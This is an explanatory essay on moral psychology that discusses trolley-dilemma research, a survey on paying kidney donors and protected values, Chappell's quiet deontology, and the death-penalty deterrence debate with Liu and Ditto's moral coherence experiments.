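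What people say about a dilemma may also differ from what they would do. In a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, people stood in front of two cages connected to an electric shock machine. Five mice in one cage were about to receive a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the person pressed a button that sent it to a single mouse in the other cage. Sixteen per cent let the five mice receive the shock, whereas 34 per cent of people who only read a description of the choice said they would. The participants' earlier answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they did. People might act differently if the victims were human, and nobody can run that experiment, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using questionnaires to sort people into types.

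### Why people trust those who refuse

In five studies published in 2016 by Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, participants judged someone who refused to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and more trustworthy than someone who accepted. They also preferred the person who refused as a partner and entrusted that person with more money in an economic game.

This helps to explain why an argument about outcomes can discredit the person who makes it. Someone who says that five lives outweigh one gives a reason for pushing the man, but her listeners may also learn that she would sacrifice them to save more people. They benefit from friends who keep promises and refrain from harming them without weighing the outcomes each time. So they may doubt her character before they have considered her argument, and she will probably think that they have changed the subject. Anscombe's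 remark about the corrupt mind is an extreme version of this response.

The suspicion is somewhat reasonable, since Carla and Dan give the same answer to the trolley question and a listener cannot tell them apart. A speaker can reduce it by saying which harms she would refuse to inflict, because Dan could name few, if any.

Awad and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Across the 23 countries with data on how easily people can form new relationships, people were more willing to accept the sacrifice where this is easier, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The team suggests that endorsing a killing is riskier where people cannot easily replace friends they lose over it. However, most of the correlation comes from Asian countries, and comparing countries cannot show that the social risk causes the difference. Researchers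 had also tested the link between refusing and trust only in Western countries, where finding new friends is relatively easy.

### Revising a principle

People often dismiss outside evidence that contradicts a moral view, as researchers have found with the death penalty. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether people would respond better to a conflict among their own beliefs. They used the principle, which most people strongly endorse, that anyone facing a matter of life and death should use "whatever means necessary" to keep as many people alive as possible. Some participants judged a series of stories that ended with the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, while a control group judged other stories. Almost everybody condemns the surgeon, so participants who had just condemned her might notice that the principle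 permits the killing.

All the participants then rated the principle on a sliding scale among several unrelated statements. Those who had judged the surgeon agreed with it less than the control group did, and about six hours later they still did. In a second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay, so nobody had prompted them to compare it with the surgeon's case while the case was fresh. They also agreed with it less than the corresponding control group did. People seem to have revised the principle, without any argument from the researchers, because they could not accept both it and their own verdict.

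About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the second part, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. The principle is also ambiguous. Someone may agree to "whatever means necessary" while thinking of risky rescues and emergency spending, and the surgeon case may simply remind her that killing is a means too. She would then have learned what the principle implies without really changing her mind. Horne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also suspect that people who have publicly committed to a position would deny that the case contradicts it.

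Still, the experiment suggests a way to argue across the divide. A deontologist can ask a consequentialist what she thinks of the surgeon instead of telling her that the act is murder. If she condemns the killing, the objection comes from her own judgement. A consequentialist can do the same by asking an absolutist about the lever, or about a case where a million lives are at stake. The method has no effect on someone who accepts what their theory implies, such as a utilitarian who would let the surgeon kill.

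The form of the question also affects people's answers. Bartels asked people about policies that knowingly do some harm to prevent a greater harm, and policies that allow the greater harm to happen. When people judged a decision on its own, those who believed in rules against the harm were less likely to approve of it. When they judged both options side by side, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. So a speaker who describes a single terrible act and one who compares the death tolls of two options appeal to different tendencies, often in the same listener.

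### Same values, limited resources

A recent theory suggests that the two ways of judging may not be rivals. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat a moral decision as a calculation that no one has enough time, information or attention to complete. A person can consider more of the people affected and the relationships between them, which they call breadth, or follow the consequences further into the future, which they call depth. Because effort is limited, more breadth means less depth. In the simplest version of their model, someone who tracks twice as many people and relationships can look only about half as far ahead. Two people who want the same thing may therefore reach different verdicts.

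They illustrate this with an invented online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three, because this stops the extremists' influence from spreading. One who looks ten steps ahead will sanction only the extremists, because resentment at punishing the connector eventually spreads through the whole network. Both moderators use the same formula for welfare, and the one who looks further ahead is right.

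On this theory, a deontologist is someone who saves effort by ruling out some acts from the start. This probably describes some people who judge by rules. It fits the consequentialist who wants a law against shooting down airliners because officials make mistakes. She and a colleague who favours case-by-case decisions could settle their disagreement with better evidence about how often officials make them.

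But the theory measures every choice by the total welfare it would produce over time, so it assumes that outcomes are what matters. In its formula, an act that breaks a rule scores minus infinity, and a rule helps the person who follows it only by reducing the number of options to examine. Saving time was not Anscombe's reason for opposing the killing of innocent people. An absolutist with unlimited information and attention would still refuse, and under the theory that refusal can only be an error. Kanwal and colleagues are right that persistent disagreement *need not* reflect different values, but this does not show that it seldom does.

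Trolley cases are a difficult test for the theory that limited resources cause the disagreement, because they demand so little effort. They involve six people and one immediate consequence, and the questioner supplies all the facts. If the theory were right, nearly everyone should agree, yet the visitors to the website split almost evenly over the footbridge. One could answer that people apply rules they learned in harder situations, where pushing someone to his death would almost never save anybody. If so, distracting or hurrying people should make them rely on those rules more. In the study of more than 1,400 people, this did not change how often they accepted the sacrifice, and in Gawronski's experiments a distracting task made people more inclined to do nothing but no less sensitive to consequences.

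## Payment for kidneys: who changes their mind when more lives are saved

Trolley questions nearly always put five lives at stake, so they cannot show whether someone who refuses to harm one person would still refuse if five thousand lives depended on it. To see who changes their mind as the benefit grows, three economists in 2017 asked whether anyone should be allowed to pay kidney donors, a question that has divided American doctors and politicians for forty years.

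### The ban and the shortage

A healthy person can live with one kidney and donate the other to a patient whose kidneys have failed. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made it a crime in the United States to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration". Shortly before the Act passed, a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, had proposed buying kidneys from poor people, some of them abroad, and selling them to American patients. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons (ASTS) and two allied organisations still defend the ban. According to ASTS's *Statement of Policy Principles and Solutions* (2023), Congress concluded that paying for organs would most harm the poorest and most vulnerable people. Iran is the only country that allows payment.

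American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, including 6,521 from living donors. More than 90,000 people were still waiting for one, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). A record 49,249 adults joined the waiting list in 2024, according to the federal transplant registry, SRTR. Several thousand people die each year for lack of a donor.

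A bill now before the U.S. Congress, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), would get around the ban without repealing it. Anyone who gave a kidney to a stranger would receive a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, and the credit would not count as "valuable consideration". Rep. Nicole Malliotakis's office predicted in *Malliotakis Reintroduces Bipartisan End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) that the law would save up to 100,000 people and at least $10 billion of public money. The bill tracker Congress Docket, on its page *End Kidney Deaths Act*, lists no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present term ends in January 2027.

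The medical organisations are less united than they were. The American Society of Transplantation signed the 2023 statement with the surgeons, but in October 2025 its board approved *A Roadmap for Removing Disincentives for Living Organ Donors*, which commits the society to examining a pilot study of financial incentives. The national transplant network's ethics committee had earlier reviewed the arguments and deliberately took no position on whether such incentives would be acceptable (OPTN, 2017). Everyone seems to agree on removing donors' losses. In early December 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Living Donor Protection Act, which protects donors' insurance and medical leave but pays them nothing (PKD Foundation, 2026).

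### Raising the number of transplants

In *Paying for Kidneys*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) surveyed 2,666 Americans recruited to match the adult population in age, sex, race and education. Respondents first read about kidney failure, the risks of donation, the kidney shortage and the ban on paying donors. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to one of eight payment schemes. The schemes varied in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or an alternative such as tuition vouchers or tax credits) and the payer (a public agency or the patient who received the kidney).

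Each respondent chose five times between the assigned scheme and the present system. They first assumed the scheme would produce 19,000 transplants a year, about as many as surgeons were then performing. The number rose with each question until it reached 38,000, enough to meet annual demand. The first answer shows what a person thinks of the scheme when it saves no additional lives, and the later answers show whether extra transplants change that opinion.

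The researchers had in mind a simple model in which a person's support for a scheme is *U* = *a* + *bQ*, where *a* is a fixed reaction to the scheme's features, *Q* is the number of extra transplants and *b* is the weight the person gives to each. The present system scores zero, so the person prefers the scheme when *U* is above zero. Someone who dislikes the scheme but values transplants has a negative *a* and a positive *b*, and changes sides when *Q* passes −*a*/*b*. The table applies this to five invented respondents, with *Q* in thousands.

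| | Fixed reaction *a* | Weight *b* | Point at which the person switches | Answers when *Q* rises from 0 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | +3 | 1 | Never | In favour every time |
| Faisal | −10 | 1 | 10,000 extra transplants | Opposed, then in favour |
| Grace | −30 | 1 | 30,000 extra transplants | Opposed every time |
| Henry | −30 | 0 | Never | Opposed every time |
| Iris | +10 | −1 | 10,000 extra transplants | In favour, then opposed |

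Iris may look strange, but she could be someone who tolerates a few paid donations and dislikes the thought of thousands.

About 46 per cent of the real respondents answered like Emma, favouring payment at every level, even with no extra transplants. About 21 per cent opposed it at every level, and 18 per cent switched from opposing to favouring it, as Faisal does. Mario Macis described this last group as people who dislike paying donors but accept it if "it can save a lot of lives" (quoted in Ercolano, 2019). Nearly 40 per cent of this group switched at the first increase, about 5,300 transplants, while 15 per cent switched only when the scheme met the whole demand. Another 4.5 per cent of respondents answered like Iris, and 11 per cent showed no clear pattern.

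Overall support rose from 57 per cent with no extra transplants to about 70 per cent with the most. Seeing the number of transplants rise from page to page may make people feel they ought to change their answer, so the team ran a second survey in which each person saw only one number. Support again rose with the number of transplants, at much the same rate.

Respondents cared far more about who paid than about how much or in what form. As transplants increased, support rose from 64 to 77 per cent when a public agency paid and from 49 to 63 per cent when the patient paid. At the average rate at which support rose with transplants, a patient-paid scheme would need nearly 22,000 extra transplants a year to make up its 15-point deficit against a publicly funded one, which is more than the largest increase in the survey.

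To check whether people would give up money for their view, the team also offered most respondents an extra dollar for letting it donate a dollar to the American Transplant Foundation, which supports wider compensation for donors. Only 21.4 per cent of those who had opposed payment every time accepted, against 42.9 per cent of the others. The opponents had evidently not answered carelessly. But a dollar is a small sacrifice, and more than half of the other respondents turned it down too, so people did not always refuse on moral grounds.

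### What refusing at every level shows

The 21 per cent are not necessarily absolutists. Elias and colleagues' model allows for someone like Grace, who values every transplant but dislikes the scheme so much that no increase in the survey is enough to win her over. Grace and Henry gave the same five answers, although she would change her mind at 30,000 extra transplants and he never would. Only a question beyond the survey's range could distinguish them. A threshold deontologist who would lift a ban to save a million people, but not 19,000, would also have refused every time.

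The model's results can also be misleading because each transplant in a paid scheme comes with a payment. Suppose Henry values each transplant but objects equally strongly to each payment. The two effects cancel out, so his *b* is zero and he looks indifferent to numbers, although he has counted both transplants and payments. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to vary the lives saved while holding the number of paid donors constant, for instance by supposing that each paid kidney started a chain of exchanges that helped several patients.

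The effect of who pays is a better guide to why people refuse. When a public agency would give donors $30,000 in a form other than cash, 10 per cent of respondents opposed the scheme however many lives it would save. When the patient would pay $100,000, also not in cash, almost 30 per cent did. The researchers assigned the schemes at random, so the two groups were alike, and roughly two-thirds of the firm refusals in the second group must come from the terms of the scheme. Those refusals cannot come from a rule against rewarding donors in any way. They might come from a narrower rule against buying a kidney, which a patient does and a public agency arguably does not, or from a fear that poor patients would lose out.

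General moral outlook does not clearly distinguish firm opponents of payment from people who switched, either. All respondents judged a dilemma in which opening a hatch in a sunken submarine would kill one crew member and save the rest. On a scale that mostly reflects this answer, where higher scores mean a more deontological outlook, people who always opposed payment averaged 0.15, those who switched averaged 0.09, and people who always favoured it averaged −0.11. The difference between the first two groups is within the margin of error. One dilemma is a poor measure of a person's ethics, but the result is what one would expect if many firm opponents differ from those who switched only in how strongly they dislike payment.

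The 46 per cent who favoured payment every time were just as unmoved by the number of transplants, though people don't usually call them absolutists. Perhaps they think it is fair to pay someone who undergoes surgery for a stranger, even if payment produces no extra kidneys.

### Values that people say they will not trade

The 21 per cent seem to be defending what Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called a protected value in 1997, meaning one that people refuse to trade for any amount of another good. Someone might say, for example, that nobody should destroy a natural forest however much money it would bring. Baron and Spranca thought that such values come from rules about what people may do, and they expected certain attitudes to go with them. People who hold a protected value tend to feel angry at the thought of a violation, and to deny that they ever have to choose between the value and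 something else. They also show quantity insensitivity, judging a violation equally wrong whatever the amount of harm or benefit. On this view, paying one kidney donor would be as bad as paying ten thousand.

In the same year, Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock proposed an explanation for the anger. They argued that people organise their relationships in a few basic ways, such as sharing within a family, taking turns among equals, obeying a superior or trading at a price. Each way has its own rules. A taboo trade-off applies the rules of one kind of relationship to something that belongs to another, such as asking a friend what she would charge for her friendship. Many people think of a kidney as something one gives, as a sister might, so even asking its price seems insulting.

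Tetlock and other colleagues tested the idea in 2000 with a story about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or save the hospital a million dollars. Readers condemned him if he chose the money. They also thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. Anscombe similarly would not argue with a person who thought executing an innocent man was an open question. When the administrator had to choose between two dying boys, readers thought better of him for deliberating at length. Offers of money in a political conflict can provoke similar condemnation.

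The theory helps explain why the End Kidney Deaths Act refers to "donation" and a tax credit and avoids the words "sale" and "price", though an economist would say the donor still receives $50,000 for a kidney. The respondents had more moral concerns about cash than about vouchers or tax credits, but the difference had little effect on how many supported the scheme.

### How firm the refusals are

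Baron suspected that people would give up many protected values after a little thought. In experiments he and Sarah Leshner published in 2000, people who had said they would never accept a certain act tried to think of cases in which its benefits might justify it. Some then withdrew the claim that no benefit could ever be enough. People were also willing to go against a protected value when both the chance and the amount of harm were small. Baron and Leshner concluded that many such statements are generalisations people make without looking for exceptions.

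Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin tested quantity insensitivity in 2007, using choices such as whether to open a dam that would save some species of fish and wipe out others. When they asked the question as earlier researchers had, people with protected values paid less attention to the numbers than other people did, as expected. When they gave people a series of choices with varying numbers, those with protected values paid more attention to the numbers than others. It makes sense that somebody who cares intensely about species would want to save as many as possible. Bartels and Medin concluded that the result depends on whether the question directs attention to the forbidden act or to what it would achieve. The kidney survey drew attention to the benefits by repeating the same choice with rising numbers, which makes the refusal of the 21 per cent more impressive than a refusal in answer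 to a single question.

The clearest dispute about declared absolutes concerns genetically modified food. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported in 2016 that 64 per cent of a sample of Americans opposed it. Of these opponents, 71 per cent agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks. Scott and colleagues called this group moral absolutists and found that they felt more disgust than other opponents at the thought of people eating such food. They inferred that evidence about safety would probably not persuade the absolutists.

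Edward Royzman and his colleagues disagreed. In 2017 they reported that fear predicted opposition better than disgust did, which suggests that opponents were worried about what the food might do to people. In 2020 they argued that much of the supposedly absolute opposition is based on the consequences people expect. This is plausible because the original question requires respondents to imagine that the risks are minor, and someone who believes modified food is dangerous may not do so. His "no matter what" then means that he doesn't believe the reassurance. Similarly, a mother who would never feed her child an untested product may be worried about harm rather than following a rule.

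Disbelief may also account for some of the refusals in the kidney survey. A respondent who thought that payment would drive away unpaid donors could have not believed the stipulated 38,000 extra transplants and chosen the present system to protect patients. Disbelief, high thresholds and dislike of a particular payer all mean that fewer than 21 per cent would refuse payment whatever the benefit. Careless answers are the only problem that could make the figure too low, because any absolutists who clicked carelessly would be among the 11 per cent without a clear pattern.

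### Which objections outcomes can answer

Several common objections to paying for kidneys have two versions. A consequentialist can weigh one version against the lives saved, but the other is a claim about the act of paying. Someone who wants to persuade an opponent of payment needs to know which version the opponent has in mind.

| Objection | As a claim about outcomes | As a claim about the act |
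|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Poor donors will suffer bad health or regret | Taking advantage of someone's need wrongs her even if she gains |
| Unfair access | Rich patients will get kidneys first | A person's wealth should never affect who gets treatment |
| The gift | Fewer people will donate without pay | A kidney that someone sells is no longer a gift |
| Dignity | People will come to see the poor as a supply of spare parts | A human body is not the kind of thing that has a price |

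Evidence and good design can answer most objections about outcomes. If a public agency pays the donors and allocates kidneys by medical need, the rich can't buy their way to the front. Spreading the credit over five years makes it less attractive to someone who needs money immediately. In a *JAMA* article of March 2025, the transplant physician Thomas Mueller and three colleagues predicted that the End Kidney Deaths Act would exploit vulnerable people, discourage unpaid donors and do little to reduce the shortage. The economist Alvin Roth replied in a letter that the journal rejected. In *JAMA declined to publish this letter on kidney donation* (2025), he called the article "strong opinions based on weak evidence". Supporters also argue that unregulated markets abroad are a poor guide because no country has tried a scheme like this one. A pilot study could resolve much of this factual dispute.

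In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel suggested separating the two kinds of objection by imagining a society without great inequality, in which nobody sells a kidney out of desperation. The objection that payment preys on the poor would not apply there. Anyone who still objected would be making what Sandel calls the corruption objection, that a market in kidneys encourages a degrading view of the person as a collection of spare parts. No pilot study could answer someone who thinks that view is wrong about what a person is, whether or not it makes anyone act worse.

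Objections of this second kind can also condemn unpaid donation. Kant is the usual authority for the claim that persons have a dignity and not a price. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he condemned giving away a tooth for transplant as well as selling one, and called either a way of partially murdering oneself. Few opponents of payment want to condemn unpaid donors. Humanize's *Human Kidney Suppliers Should Be Donors Not Vendors* (2025) runs into a similar difficulty when it objects that the government would be "paying people to harm themselves". Unpaid donors also undergo surgery and lose a kidney, and Humanize wants people to keep donating. Opponents who make these objections have to explain why payment turns an admirable sacrifice into a degrading one.

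The kidney survey gives some idea of how much the two kinds of objection matter to the public. Half of the respondents rated their scheme on six points, including exploitation, fairness to patients and human dignity, on scales from −10 to +10. Concern about unfairness to other patients, which good design can remove, best explained opposition to payment by patients. Across all the schemes, though, concern about dignity was most closely linked to opposition. Each extra point of concern about dignity went with a fall of about 1.3 percentage points in support, compared with 0.9 for unfairness to patients and 0.6 for exploitation. The ratings overlap so much that these figures are only a rough guide. Concern about dignity also fell slightly as the number of transplants rose, by about one point on the 21-point scale between the lowest number and the highest. Perhaps some respondents thought that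 leaving a patient to die on dialysis also violates dignity.

### Does a rule for me give me a reason to stop you?

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, argues that even a sincere absolutist should stay out of the public debate. A constraint on my own acts gives me a reason not to buy a kidney, but it doesn't necessarily give me a reason to stop you from buying one, especially if I agree that the result will be better. Chappell uses the term "quiet" deontologists for people who hope for the best outcome but won't use forbidden means to achieve it. "Robust" deontologists want everybody else to obey the constraint too.

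Chappell illustrates the quiet view with a robot on the footbridge that will push the large man in front of the trolley if most of the votes cast by onlookers are in favour. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the others are quiet deontologists. The deontologists may refuse to vote for pushing, because that could make them accomplices. But they want the five workers to live, so they have no reason to vote against it. They should abstain and let the utilitarian's single vote save the five. In the same way, he says, quiet deontologists should stop campaigning against kidney markets, and should decline a seat on a bioethics council and recommend a consequentialist instead.

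One obvious reply is to be a robust deontologist, as Setiya thinks most people who accept a constraint against killing already are. Chappell argues against this view by comparing three outcomes. In the first, five murders take place. In the second, someone kills one person and thereby prevents the five murders. In the third, someone kills one person to prevent them but fails, and six people die. The third is worse than the second by five murders, but worse than the first by only one killing. A robust deontologist looking on prefers the first to the second. The gap between the first and the third must then be larger than the gap between the second and the third, so one killing by a would-be rescuer matters more to the onlooker than five murders, which seems to show too little respect for the five.

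The robust deontologist can deny that the onlooker's hopes add up in this way. She may hope that nobody kills an innocent person, yet have no scale on which one such hope is five times as strong as another. Chappell's argument doesn't work against someone who refuses to add hopes together, but she must then explain why five murders are worse than one, which she surely believes.

Another reply appeals to the victim's rights. A nurse who discovers the surgeon's secret plan to kill a healthy patient may stop the surgeon, and most people think she should. The patient has a right not to be killed, and other people may normally defend a person's rights. A quiet deontologist has to say that the nurse should hope the operation goes ahead. Many deontologists will take that as a reason to give up the quiet view, but it does not support the case against paying for kidneys, because nobody kills a paid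 donor and she has agreed to the operation. To justify stopping her, the objector has to show that payment wrongs her despite her consent, perhaps because poverty left her no real choice. Whether it did is largely a question of fact, and the answer will vary with the size of the payment, the waiting period and the donor's circumstances.

Chappell's challenge is strongest against objections that do not depend on outcomes. If a sale wrongs neither the donor nor the patient and violates only the idea that bodies have no price, it is hard to see what entitles a third person to prevent it while patients die. The objector might answer that buying organs corrupts a society and makes it a worse place to live. Chappell's argument allows this answer because it does not depend on any particular ranking of outcomes. But the objector is then counting corruption as a bad outcome, and a consequentialist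 may ask how many deaths it outweighs.

Unlike an onlooker, a member of Congress who votes for the End Kidney Deaths Act helps to do what the constraint forbids, because the government itself would pay. Chappell can accept that she should not vote for it, and he denies that people who abstain share the blame for what their government does. The German constitutional judges thought some constraints bind the state. If a ban on buying organs is one of these, citizens have a reason to hold the state to it that doesn't depend on avoiding wrongdoing themselves. They would still have to show that the ban binds the state as the duty not to kill the passengers does.

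The survey could not distinguish quiet deontologists from robust ones, because respondents could not abstain from choosing between the new scheme and the present system. Some of the 21 per cent may have kept choosing the present system only because they did not want to endorse payment, while hoping that enough other people would.

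## The death penalty: when each side believes the facts also favour it

The kidney survey could specify how many extra transplants each scheme would produce. Researchers have argued for decades about how many murders an execution prevents in the United States, and they have not settled the question. People who think that murderers deserve to die tend to believe that executions deter murder. People who think that executions are wrong in themselves tend to believe that they deter nobody and that courts often condemn the innocent. This pattern suggests that people's moral views influence what they believe about the facts.

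### Eighteen murders

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule tried to separate the moral question from the factual one. They started from a national study by economists suggesting that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. They did not vouch for the figure, and one of them had moral doubts about the death penalty, but they asked what opponents would say if it were correct.

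Opponents usually answer that the state carries out an execution, whereas a murderer commits the murder that the state fails to deter. Sunstein and Vermeule think this distinction, however much it matters for individuals, does not suit governments, because they are always choosing one set of policies over another. A governor who left domestic violence unpunished could not excuse himself by saying he had done nothing. On their argument, a state that chooses life imprisonment when executions would save many more people is also responsible for the deaths that executions would have prevented.

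Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule expected consequentialists to conclude that, if each execution prevents about eighteen murders, executions are required and not merely allowed. They thought most deontologists should agree, because most accept that a constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake, and eighteen lives for one plausibly meets that threshold. They admitted that they could not convince an opponent who thinks executions violate a right, holds governments less responsible for what they fail to prevent than for what they do, and accepts no threshold.

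Opponents of the death penalty can't rely on the rule against killing the innocent, which protected the surgeon's patient, because most people on death row are guilty. Opponents need a wider rule that also protects murderers. Sunstein and Vermeule point out that police may shoot a hostage-taker to save his hostages, and ask why an execution is so different. Nagel's account of hostile treatment suggests an answer. He thought you may attack someone only in response to something about that person, such as the danger he poses. A hostage-taker is dangerous now, while a prisoner in a cell usually isn't. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that some prisoners kill guards and other inmates, but that would justify executing only the dangerous ones.

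### What Steiker rejects

Carol Steiker of Harvard Law School replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, capital punishment is not morally required*. She thought there were powerful reasons to reject the deterrence studies, but her moral argument does not depend on those reasons. She granted that government is a special kind of moral agent but denied that this makes a murder the state fails to deter equivalent to an execution. To treat the two as equivalent, she argued, Sunstein and Vermeule must also give up the distinction between killing people on purpose and adopting a policy knowing that some people will die. A state that raises its speed limit can be sure that more drivers will die, but few people would say that it had executed them.

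Steiker also objected that executions are punishments, and that a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. It may be out of proportion to the crime, courts may impose it unequally, or it may violate the prisoner's dignity. States do not rape rapists or torture torturers, although doing so might deter others. She asked what Sunstein and Vermeule could say against such punishments if they saved enough lives, or against punishing a murderer by killing his innocent relatives. They could hardly answer that these practices would do more harm than good in the real world, because they had asked their own opponents to set aside doubts of that kind.

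Steiker also denied that accepting a threshold commits a deontologist to executions. In the surgeon's case, some threshold deontologists would keep the constraint even if breaking it saved a thousand people, so eighteen is a low number. It is also unclear whether a threshold applies to each execution or to the whole programme. At eighteen lives per execution, a hundred executions would save 1,800 people, which exceeds a threshold of a thousand, but each execution alone would save too few to meet it.

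The legal scholar Youngjae Lee accepts more of Sunstein and Vermeule's case. Lee argues in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* that a state cannot escape responsibility for preventable murders by saying that it only foresaw or allowed them. But Lee notes that the argument extends beyond the death penalty. Courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt free some murderers, a few of whom kill again. If the state must execute people to prevent murders, it may also have to convict people on weaker evidence.

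Some supporters of the death penalty judge by rules as strictly as any opponent. Kant held that if the people of an island decided to disband and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Deterrence could not be his reason, because there would be no society left to protect. Sunstein and Vermeule tested this view with the example of Israel, which did not execute terrorists, partly because executions would probably have increased terrorism. They asked whether people who think justice requires the death penalty believe Israel was acting immorally. Kant would presumably say yes. Evidence about the murder rate is as irrelevant to him as it is to an absolutist who thinks the state may never kill a prisoner.

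### What the studies can establish

In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the U.S. government on science, reviewed the studies done since executions became lawful again in 1976. It concluded that we cannot tell from this research whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged, and said that nobody should use the studies to decide policy. Opponents sometimes cite this as proof that executions do not deter, a claim the committee also rejected. Its chair, the criminologist Daniel Nagin, said in KUNC's *Death Penalty Research Flawed, Expert Panel Says* (2012) that "nobody is well-served by unsupportable claims" on any side of the question.

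The Death Penalty Information Center's *National Research Council Concludes Deterrence Studies Should Not Influence Death Penalty* lists the flaws the committee found. The studies ignored the other punishments states impose for murder, so a researcher could credit executions with an effect that really came from longer prison terms. They relied on implausible ideas about how potential murderers judge their risk of execution, a subject on which little is known. Their statistical models also needed assumptions the committee did not find credible. The economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers had pointed out, in the same issue as Sunstein and Vermeule, that states execute so few people that any effect is hard to detect among the large yearly changes in the murder rate.

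The committee's conclusion weakens a fallback argument made by Sunstein and Vermeule. They said that governments often act against a serious danger before they are certain of it, so a significant chance that executions save lives might be enough. If each execution saves either eighteen people or nobody, and all lives count equally, an execution saves more lives than it takes on average whenever the chance of deterrence is above 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. But this calculation ignores the possibility that executions cause murders, perhaps by making killing seem more acceptable. Joanna Shepherd, one of the economists whose work they cite, estimated that executions had reduced murders in six states and increased them in thirteen. If an execution were as likely to cause eighteen murders as to prevent eighteen, the expected number of murders prevented would be zero.

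Later research has not shown that the death penalty deters homicide. In 2022 Stephen Oliphant compared states that had suspended executions with weighted combinations of states that had not, and found no evidence that the suspensions had raised homicide rates. This makes a large deterrent effect less likely, but a study of only a few suspensions cannot rule out a small one.

### Public arguments and private reasons

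Politicians still argue as if the evidence were clear. When Nebraska's legislators abolished the state's death penalty in 2015 over their governor's veto, supporters of the ban said that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. Governor Pete Ricketts said that executions were consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Voters restored the penalty the following year. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto use the dispute in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* to illustrate how people on each side can believe that both morality and the evidence support them.

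When Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty in 2014 why they favoured it, 35 per cent gave answers such as "an eye for an eye", another 14 per cent said that murderers deserve it, and only 6 per cent mentioned deterrence. Among opponents, 40 per cent said that it is wrong to take a life, while 17 per cent mentioned wrongful convictions. These answers suggest that deterrence mattered much less to supporters than to the politicians who spoke for them. Support has since fallen to 52 per cent, according to Gallup's October 2025 poll.

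Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross had found something similar in a survey of 500 Californians, published in 1983. Information about deterrence and discrimination had little bearing on whether people supported the death penalty, and the respondents knew it. Most said they would keep their view even if they were wrong about deterrence. When Ellsworth and Ross offered a list of reasons, people tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people had not based their position on these reasons, and that the position probably expressed their idea of what kind of person they were.

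People may argue so much about deterrence and error partly because practical arguments might persuade listeners who do not share their principles. But persuasion cannot be the whole explanation, because people also give factual answers that suit their side in anonymous surveys, where they have nobody to persuade.

### Liu and Ditto's experiments

The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto call the tendency moral coherence. They think that people dislike believing that the right act has bad results, and reduce the conflict by adjusting their beliefs about the results. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), they tested this with 1,567 visitors to a website where psychologists study moral attitudes. The survey covered the death penalty, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms (*Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Pacific Standard).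 For each issue, participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the practice was, and whether it would be wrong even if it worked. They then estimated its costs and benefits.

On all four issues, the more strongly people thought a practice was wrong regardless of its benefits, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected. For example, those who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy were also more likely to think that condoms don't prevent pregnancy well. Liu and Ditto found this connection across the political spectrum, though it was somewhat stronger among conservatives, people with strong moral convictions, and those who considered themselves well informed. Similarly, a dissertation by Cao (2026) reports that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements without making them more accurate.

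The pattern appeared even in the footbridge case, where people who thought it immoral to push the large man also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more. In most trolley studies, researchers tell participants that the man's body will stop the trolley and assume they believe it. If participants doubt it, some refusals that look like obedience to a rule may partly reflect a lower estimate of the lives saved.

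The survey alone cannot show that moral views shape factual beliefs. People may oppose the death penalty because they think it doesn't work, as a consequentialist would. Asking whether it is wrong "even if" it works was meant to rule this out, but people may not believe what the question asks them to assume, as may have happened with some opponents of genetically modified food.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which they measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment, gave them an essay arguing that it is either inherently moral or inherently immoral, and measured the beliefs again. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other cost or benefit. Each essay moved its readers' moral views in the intended direction, but it also changed their factual beliefs. Readers of the essay against capital punishment came to think it was less likely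 to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people, while readers of the essay in favour came to expect more benefits and fewer costs.

This result is difficult to explain if moral views always follow from factual ones, since the readers had learned nothing about effectiveness. The moral argument could have changed their answers without any self-deception. An essay about why state killing is wrong may remind readers of an exonerated prisoner they once read about, and someone who remembers more such cases will reasonably estimate that mistakes are more common. Readers may also have noticed the essay's purpose and tried to answer consistently.

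### When the two beliefs belong together

Moral and factual beliefs can also go together for good reasons. Someone who distrusts the police and the courts may think both that the state should not have the power to kill and that it will often kill the wrong person. Both opinions follow from that distrust, and neither needs to have biased the other.

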